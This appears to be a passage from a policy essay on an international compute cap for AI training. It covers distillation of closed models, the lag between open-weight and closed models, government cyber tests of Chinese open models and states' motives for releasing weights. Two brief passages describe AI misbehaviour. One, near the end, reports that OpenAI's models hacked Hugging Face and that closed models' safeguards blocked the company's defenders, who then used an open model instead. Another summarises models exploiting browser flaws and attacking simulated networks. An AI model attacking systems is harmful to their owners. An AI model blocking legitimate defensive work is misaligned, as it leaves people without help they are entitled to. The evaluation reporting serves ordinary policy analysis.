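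Companies that sell closed models forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic accepts that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a legitimate technique that leading laboratories routinely use on their own models. It objects to how these developers gained access to Claude, and to distilled models that lack the original's safeguards.

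Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek collected from its own models for R1. If the exchanges were as long as those examples, training a model of V3's size on all of them once would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. The draft would require approval for that run, which would be far below the level of compute it bans.

The American government joined the accusers in September with NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the accused. The three agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it omits the cost of data taken from American models. If they are right, V3's training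 compute also understates what it took to produce the model. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of that training.

The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released about seven months after R1, so the list must partly concern later updates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may use for training. The agencies also claim that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to fine-tune a model on Claude's answers, but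 far too short to train K3's base model on them.

OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China had already threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. By October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The accusers have good evidence of large-scale copying but have published much less evidence that Chinese developers depend on it.

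Closed companies can partly defend themselves against distillation. The agencies recommend watching for accounts with unusual patterns of use, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Martindale thinks direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, but developers who buy other people's conversations with a model are harder to catch. None of these defences is available for an open-weight teacher, because users run it on their own machines, where its developer can't monitor their queries.

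### Spending more compute on inference

A user can also get better answers without changing any weights. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it answer the same question several times and keep the most common answer. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% with majority voting.

R1 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write a token, at two operations per active weight. Sixteen answers of 10,000 tokens each take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is very little compute for one question, but a million such questions would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, more than a training run may use without approval. The draft would not count any of this compute, because it defines a training run as a process that changes a model's weights.

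Extra inference can partly replace post-training. *Thomson* (2026) compared an open 397-billion-weight Qwen model with a version that its developers had trained further. With one pass per question, the original averaged 65.1 across four groups of tests and the trained version 71.9. Combining four passes raised the original's score to 71.2, at four times the running cost. Four passes raised the trained version's score by only two points. A cap on post-training would thus have raised these developers' running costs more than it lowered capability, at least on those tests. This is expensive for a company with millions of customers, since it pays the higher price on every question, but a small group with one hard problem might hardly notice the extra expense.

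Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs, such as OpenAI's reasoning models, that progress depends less on training compute than it did. They think their draft would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had warned that later agreements might need to cover inference or post-training. They also consider slow connections a promising way to block large training runs, and suggest allowing fast links only within small groups of perhaps 128 chips.

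Slow connections would hinder reinforcement learning less, because most of the work is generating answers. A developer could use many small groups of chips to generate and score answers, then collect only the successful ones for a short training run elsewhere. The generating and scoring step looks like ordinary inference. DeepSeek gathered its 600,000 reasoning examples in much the same way, by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the correct ones.

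### Hardware as a limit

Weights are useful only to someone with enough memory and computing power to run them, and most private users cannot run the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). Holding the weights in memory would take at least 25 well-equipped Mac minis, which would run the model very slowly, if at all. 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that a suitable set of 64 chips costs about 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) and draws 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver.

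K3's published files also don't fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the draft treaty allows an unmonitored cluster. An owner could compress the model or keep part of it in cheaper, slower memory, but would lose quality or speed. *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026) stresses that the model needs serious hardware at scale. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new consumer subscriptions three days after it announced K3. This suggests that most people will use K3 through a hosting company, which governments can find and regulate.

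R1 fits on an unmonitored cluster, but the cluster's owner would struggle to retrain the whole model. Repeating all 147,000 chip-hours of R1's post-training on 16 H100s would take more than a year. Ordinary training also needs several times as much memory as inference, because the program has to store corrections and running averages for every weight, so the owner would probably have to train a small set of added weights instead. The estimate of 73 days for such a cluster to reach 10²³ FLOP is therefore optimistic for anyone trying to retrain R1 in full.

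Chip controls also limit how many copies can run at once. Running R1 at a tenth of their peak speed, which is reasonable for a well-run service, 16 H100s could generate about 21,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 1,000 users at 20 tokens a second each. To serve a million users, or run a million copies for research, a government would need about 16,000 H100s, a data centre that foreign intelligence services could probably find. A cap combined with chip controls would therefore still restrict states that want to use public models on a national scale, but it would do much less to restrict a group that needs only a few copies.

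Smaller models would remove the memory limit first. Most people who talked about running R1 at home in 2025 were using its distilled versions, some of which fit on a single Mac mini. Moonshot published no small versions of K3, but anyone with access to the full model could make some with about as little compute as DeepSeek used for its distilled versions. These would be weaker than K3, but training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues warn that if the threefold yearly trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers.

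Cheaper chips with more memory would let a small group run a model as large as K3 and finish a reinforcement learning run in weeks rather than the year it takes now. Better software has a similar effect, and the models can help write it. According to Moonshot's technical report, as summarised by 吕, K3 spent 24 hours rewriting four of the small programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and cut the running time of three of them by 55% to 74%. If results like that carry over to everyday use, a public model could reduce the computing power needed to run it, and chip controls would restrict users a little less each year. Cheaper hardware would not provide a better base model or a stronger teacher, and under a cap those would have to come mainly from models developers had trained before the cut-off date.

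## What a release before the cut-off date would put beyond reach

Governments would need months or years to negotiate a compute cap, and developers would know roughly what limit was coming. A model published in the meantime would pre-empt the cap by putting a level of capability permanently beyond its reach. This would be true whether a company published the model to win customers or a government published it to weaken the cap.

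Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a company could train a model before the cut-off date and publish it afterwards. How much a cap can achieve depends partly on how capable public models are when it takes effect. Their capability depends on how long the talks last and on the open-closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one.

### Measuring the open-closed lag

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

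Epoch AI uses a generous test for whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model counts as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

Two more recent estimates are close to Epoch AI's lower figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. That lag applies only at GLM-5.2's score of 51. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to reach that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro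 was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days.

The estimated lag is longer when the test questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI acknowledges the same pattern and thinks open developers may tune their models harder for public tests. It also warns that leading companies don't always release their best models, so open models trail the systems inside those companies by more than these figures.

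For a compute cap, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the average lag across all abilities, and cyberattack is the best-measured of these dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a cyber index, described in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the top open model.

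| Estimate | Measure | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo | 93 days, 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Several | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private |
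| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the lag in general capabilities had grown slightly. A planner could reasonably assume a lag of about six months, and should check that the plan still works if the lag is three months or nine.

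### Official tests of Chinese open models

Government testers have repeatedly ranked Chinese models at the top of the open-weight field but below the best American closed models. CAISI, the American testing body, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, though behind leading American systems.

There was more disagreement about GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had come out in April 2026, so this would put GLM-5.2 about two months behind at most. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that it was the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability level with Opus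 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI still judged it to be probably the strongest open model for coding.

The choice of test explains much of the dispute. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the public science test GPQA Diamond, slightly above Opus 4.8 at 90.9%, but scores that close to the maximum can't distinguish between strong models. CAISI also used a benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language. Because the benchmark is private, developers could not have trained on its questions. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai's claim may hold for familiar coding tests, but CAISI's figure is a better guide to how the model would handle a new problem.

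British and American officials tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

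The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once somebody had given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route to the goal, so a well-run company would be harder to attack successfully.

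These results are preliminary, because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the officials could run, and their overall cyber score for K3 uses only ExploitBench. They still fit poorly with a simple reading of Moonshot's own benchmarks, which generally place K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. CAISI had scored those two models at 41% and 38% on ExploitBench earlier in July, with a setup that seems to have differed slightly. A model can be near the frontier on average but well behind it in the ability that most worries a government.

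Such a reprieve may be short, as Z.ai's next model showed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company said in August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing. It then published them under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The test differed from ExploitBench, so the scores can't be compared, but it showed that a public model could now attack a real browser.

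### The cut-off arithmetic

Suppose open models trail closed ones by L months and the cut-off date comes M months after talks begin. On the cut-off date, the best open models will match the best closed models available M − L months after talks began. If M is larger than L, the public will have the equivalent of a closed model released after talks began.

Past dates make this easier to see. If talks had begun on 1 September 2025, the closed models matched in public on the cut-off date would have been these, with their ECI scores from Epoch AI:

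| Cut-off date | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 (M = 6) | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | GPT-5 (150) | o3 (147) |
| 1 June 2026 (M = 9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (157) | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | GPT-5 (150) |
| 1 September 2026 (M = 12) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (157) | Gemini 3 Pro (153) |

Extending the talks by a month has the same effect as shortening the lag by a month. With a six-month lag, six months of talks would have left the public with the equivalent of GPT-5, the best closed model available when the talks began. Another six months of talks would have added the equivalents of two generations of Google's Gemini.

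The middle column matches the record fairly well. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was public by 1 June 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6, above GPT-5 and a little below Gemini 3 Pro. The difference from Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error, so a lag slightly shorter than six months would also fit.

Delay matters more now than it did then. The best closed score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, about one point a month. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, an increase of more than two points a month. If open developers followed at a constant lag, each month of talks would put about twice as much additional capability beyond the reach of a cap as it did a year earlier. But that lag was measured on past models, and open developers may not keep pace with a faster leader.

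Fable 5.2 is a natural point of comparison for talks that began in December 2026. Open models would match it by about February 2027 if they trailed by the shortest lag Raschka gives, or by September 2027 if they trailed by ten months. Talks that followed the staged route in the Scher draft would be very unlikely to finish before February and could easily run past September.

### Stronger models under a fixed limit

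Public models would still improve under a cap even if nobody had published anything before it, because better training methods and data produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

Epoch AI's estimates show how large this effect has been for open models trained with roughly similar compute:

| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 121 |
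| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146 |

In 20 months the score rose by 25 points, three times the gap between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while training compute less than doubled. Some of the gain came from using more compute at inference, because R1 and V3.2 reason at length before they answer.

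The same progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points higher 21 months later, with less than a sixth of the compute. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sevenfold in that time. Because V3 beat GPT-4's score rather than just matching it, the true improvement was probably somewhat faster than the trend.

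The price of using a capability has fallen too. AISI compared pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, which reflect profit margins or discounts as well as computing costs. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

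To judge what a release adds, one can ask how long developers working under the cap would need to produce an equally good model from scratch. If methods improve by a factor g each year, and the released model was trained with the methods of the cut-off date, its head start in years is:

T = log(released model's compute ÷ permitted compute) ÷ log(g)

With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula gives:

| Released model's compute | Head start if g = 3 | Head start if g = 2 |
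|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |

A release before the cut-off date is responsible for the public having a model that the cap would otherwise have prevented, but only until better methods would have let somebody train and publish an equally good model within the limit. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120B, that head start is about a year and a half, so it would be wrong to blame the release for everything the public can do five years later.

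The released model's head start grows as progress slows, so the better a treaty is at stopping progress, the more it matters which models were public on the first day. If the Scher draft's restrictions on research worked perfectly, g would be 1 and developers under the cap would never catch up with the released model.

In practice the two effects overlap. The updated R1 shares V3's base model and accounts for nine of the thirteen points gained between V3 and V3.2 in the table. Much of the gain that year therefore came from improved post-training of weights that were already public. Under a cap, owners of a released model could extend its head start by applying new methods within the post-training limit. Developers can also train new models on a released model's outputs. The formula is best read as a minimum for a released model that people keep improving.

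### When pre-emption would fail

Suppose closed models first reach a dangerous capability d months after talks begin, open models lag them by L months, and the cut-off date comes when the talks end, after M months. Open models reach the capability before the cut-off date only if d + L is less than M. If talks last 12 months, a capability that closed models reach in month 2 becomes public before the cut-off date if the lag is 7 months, but not if it is 11.

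The sum should use the lag for the dangerous capability, which may be much longer than the average lag. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four to seven months, at a level they had reached by February 2026. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution even once, which suggests that the hardest steps may take longer to copy.

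Governments or companies could also lengthen the lag by withholding weights. Mark Witzke, a specialist in American and Chinese technology policy, told Shen that China might come to see models with abilities like Mythos's as too dangerous to release. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats to China's own interests will lead officials to favour control. A short delay, like the two weeks Z.ai imposed on GLM-5.3, would rarely push a release past the cut-off date. But if the weights were not published at all, open developers would have to catch up under the cap.

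A surprise cut-off reduces M instead. If the two governments agreed in private and the ban took effect on the day they announced it, the public would have only the equivalent of closed models from L months earlier. Under the Scher draft, a company that had planned a release for the following month could still go ahead, so the governments would also need a rule on publication. The plan would be hard to keep secret because it would involve officials in both countries and probably some of the companies that own the chips. Backdating the cut-off would make recent training illegal after the fact, but people would keep the copies they already had.

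The remaining possibility is that a dangerous capability needs more training compute than open developers can obtain. Epoch AI estimates that leading open models of late 2025 and January 2026 took about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Kimi K3 probably took more. It has 104 billion active weights, so its training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, slightly more tokens than DeepSeek used for V3.

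So far, using more compute has given closed developers little lasting lead over open models. Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, scored 147 in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 the following January with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. This comparison favours open models, because Grok 4's score was low for so large a run and Epoch AI labels its compute estimate speculative. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, and K2.5 scored within two points of it with less than a tenth of the compute.

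An ability that depended on scale would still take less compute to produce over time, like the others. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP at the cut-off date and training efficiency kept tripling each year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce it after a little more than six years.

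## Would a state release models to weaken a cap?

A government that saw a cap coming could urge its companies to publish their best models before the cut-off date. Its willingness to do so would depend on how openness affects a race between rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this effect in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, several years before anyone could download a capable chatbot.

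### What openness does to a race

Bostrom used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them come mainly from computing power and data. More developers can then work near the frontier, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

Bostrom worried most that a small lead would make developers less cautious. Suppose the leading developer has built a very powerful system and needs another six months to design and test a way of controlling it. A developer far ahead can take that time, but one with rivals close behind may lose its lead by stopping, and if there are enough rivals, at least one will probably continue without safeguards. A small lead also discourages safety measures that reduce performance. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than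 an unsafe one, which could make a developer in a close race lose its lead.

The six months were only an illustration, but open-weight models trailed closed ones by about that long in 2026. If a closed developer stopped for six months, anyone could download a model about as good as its own by the time it resumed. A cap partly solves this problem because everyone has to stop at once, so nobody loses a lead by obeying. Open releases make a cap more useful but also harder to agree on, because they add competitors who would have to join.

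Publishing weights narrows the gap between rivals more than the openness Bostrom described, because a rival can download a trained model instead of needing chips to train one from a published algorithm. The two sides would still differ in how many copies they can run and how well they can train the next model.

Openness might also make a cap easier to accept. Bostrom suggests that rivals have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose the race. A country that already has a good public model would also lose less from a freeze than one without. But Bostrom adds that a developer who can return to secrecy has not credibly committed to sharing. DeepSeek, for example, could keep its next model closed even though it can't take back R1.

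### A model with two states

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates who gains and who loses from a release. It has two states, one rich in computing power and one poor, and measures capability on a single scale similar to Epoch AI's index.

On the cut-off date, the rich state's best model scores 170, the poor state's 160, and the best public model 150. Both states keep their existing models, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. A new model trained within the limit scores 140. Without a cap, the rich state would have reached 200 two years later, the poor state 185, and everyone else, relying on public models, 180.

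Under the cap, each party uses the best model it can lawfully get. The capability that the cap denies to a party is:

D = U − max(O, P, N)

U is the level the party would have reached without a cap, O is the best model it already owns, P is the best public model, and N is the best new model it can train within the limit. If the public level is 150, the cap denies the poor state 185 − 160 = 25 points. In the table, the public level rises and everything else stays the same.

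| Public level at the cut-off date | Denied to the rich state | Denied to the poor state | Denied to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 160 (poor state publishes its best model) | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 170 (rich state publishes its best model) | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 180 (somebody trains and publishes a stronger one during the talks) | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Open-weight releases weaken a cap's effect on outsiders first. When the poor state publishes its best model, everyone else gains ten points, but the cap restrains both states as much as before, because the rich state already has a better model and the poor state already has the one it published. A release weakens the cap's effect on a government only if the published model is better than the one that government already has.

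How much damage a release does therefore depends on whether the cap is mainly meant to prevent misuse or superintelligence. Suppose a small group could build a biological weapon with the help of a model that scores 165. A cap would keep that help from outsiders if the public level were 150 or 160, but not if it were 170, because they would already have a capable enough model. If governments mainly want to prevent a superintelligent system that scores 200, the cap still works in every row.

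The model leaves out theft, secret training and the post-training of public models, which would raise P after the cut-off date. Better methods would raise N, and a release would stop mattering once N passed the released model's level. The model also treats each state as the owner of its AI models, but in both countries companies own them and decide what to publish.

### Why the state with less compute might release

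The poor state has reasons to publish even if nobody proposes a cap. Outside developers improve its models for free, and foreign customers who can download a good model spend less on the rival's closed ones. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China that Chinese policymakers value open-weight AI partly because it reduces the impact of American chip controls.

Foreign users could also become a lobby against limits. Under the Scher draft they would keep the models they had, but a country that had built its public services on Chinese models would want better versions, and a training cap would delay them. Some of these users already argue publicly for access to technology. In September 2026 Pakistan, a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, told the United Nations Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg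 (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interpreted this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open source.

Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told the council that after OpenAI's models hacked the company that summer, its staff tried to defend it with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead. Someone with that experience may well oppose a rule that would slow the supply of such models, even with no loyalty to the Chinese government.

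The main argument against expecting such releases is that a cap would hold back the leader. In the model, the rich state's lead grows from 10 points to 15 without a cap but stays at 10 with one. A state that expects to fall further behind should want the cap, and would hurt itself by releasing models that made a cap impossible to agree on. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applied the same logic to an American slowdown.

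A high cap, such as the 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose, would especially benefit China. American companies already train with far more compute than Chinese companies, so they would reach the cap long before Chinese companies, which could keep increasing their training compute in the meantime.

That advantage depends on the poor state falling further behind without a cap. Suppose instead that its chip industry is catching up and it would reach 195. The gap would then shrink to 5 points, whereas a cap would freeze it at 10. China's interest in a cap therefore depends on how much computing power it expects to have.

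Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, shows how uncertain the American lead in computing power is. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 to 1 by 2030. With strict enforcement of chip controls, it would reach 12 to 1 in 2027 and could be between 5 and 17 to 1 by 2030, depending on how fast China expanded its own chip production. China would gain most from a cap if American controls worked and its own chip production grew slowly, so a Chinese official who expected production to grow quickly would see less reason to want one.

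The slowdown proposals now coming from American companies are also less attractive to China than the cap in the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models, and asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for "speed limits" on the use of AI to build better AI, and repeated that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. By Rhodium Group's account, the reasoning is that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely adopt them only if it slows China too.

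Beijing would see that package as a way to preserve or even widen the American lead. A country that is behind could reasonably resist it and still welcome a cap that treated both sides alike. Public models would help that country resist, because other countries would see that they had something to lose.

### Why the state with more compute might release

Bostrom's argument suggests a reason for the rich state to publish. If everybody has the same models and methods, computing power matters more, and the state with the most chips can run the most copies and retrain them fastest. In the table, the rich state could publish its best model and leave its rival with little to sell, giving up its lead in quality while keeping its lead in hardware.

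The release would also weaken the case for a cap. With the public level at 170, the cap denies outsiders only 10 points, down from 30. A government that disliked limits could tell its voters and allies that a cap had come too late to be worthwhile.

However, the rich state would give up a great deal. Its rival would get a model that the rival had not managed to train, and the rich state's own companies would lose much of the income that pays for their chips. This is one reason American developers keep most of their best models closed, even though the AI Action Plan encourages them to publish.

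Releasing models to weaken a cap would also be unnecessary for a powerful state that doesn't want one, because it can refuse to sign. No cap on chips could work without the United States, whose companies own most of the known AI computing power. China has nearly as strong a veto, since American leaders would be unlikely to accept a limit that China ignored.

Releasing models to sabotage a cap makes more sense for a government that can't easily refuse to sign one. It might face strong pressure from its allies or public, or want credit for signing an agreement that would do little. A smaller country with a good AI company might also try it, because the large powers could agree on a cap without consulting it. In the United States, officials who oppose a cap might encourage companies to publish models while their colleagues negotiate.

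### Four motives for the same release

Releasing a model can weaken a cap regardless of why a state does it. Four motives for a release are easy to confuse, but each should lead a government to behave differently.

| Motive | What the government wants | How it would behave |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating a cap | To make the limit useless or not worth signing | Hurry releases out before the cut-off date, even at a loss |
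| Bargaining | To be paid for restraint | Threaten further releases and offer to hold them back for a price |
| Commerce or influence | Customers, prestige, standards | Let companies keep a model closed when that pays better |
| Ignorance of any cap | Whatever it wanted before | Carry on as usual when talks begin |

Once a company has published a model, its government can no longer offer to withhold it, so the next model is the useful one in bargaining. A state that wanted to trade would therefore hold back its best weights while the talks continued.

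Commerce and influence are the motives that best fit the Chinese record. Some companies released open models to win customers, while others kept their best models closed under the same national policy. Moonshot restricted commercial hosting in Kimi K3's licence, which a state trying to spread capability as widely as possible before a deadline would have no reason to want. The government is more interested in influence. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, describes how Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" as arguments for its vision of global governance.

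China plausibly did not know about proposals to cap training compute when the earliest models were released. DeepSeek published R1 months before Scher and colleagues finished their draft treaty, and China's policy of openness is even older. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for releases after September 2026, because by then Chinese officials were publicly responding to calls to slow AI down. They could still have thought a binding cap was too remote to plan for.

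No public evidence shows that either government has offered to hold back weights in return for a concession, although China could propose such a trade. According to Sharma, China is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models, and Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit.

Some Chinese scholars have come close to describing release as a way around foreign rules. Cheung and Wang quote a June 2026 article by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who observe that American law treats uploaded weights as published. In their view, this lets Chinese models spread around the world in a way American regulators find hard to stop. Zhang and Xu are discussing American export rules and don't speak for the Chinese government, but officials could easily apply the same reasoning to a cap.

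### What Chinese officials have said

No known official statement from either government links open releases to a limit on training compute. Chinese leaders have endorsed open source and warned about losing control of AI, sometimes in the same text, without treating one as a problem for the other.

Xi (2026) encouraged open source and then urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, the speech that opened the Shanghai conference in July. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But she found it unclear whether Chinese leaders share safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals of its own. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change of emphasis,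 since Chinese leaders had usually left safety until the end of their speeches. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

Xi's warning about loss of control is weak evidence against a plan to defeat a cap, because a leader with such a plan would have little reason to publicise one of the best arguments for a cap. But Xi gave up nothing by making the warning, and it committed China to no limit. In the speech, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and Chinese officials could make the same objection to a cap they thought unfair.

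The proposal to slow down drew a sharper response. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering would only disrupt global AI governance and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). No other known official statement comes closer to contrasting openness with a slowdown. But "open" in Chinese diplomacy usually refers to access for all countries, and Guo mentioned neither weights nor computing power.

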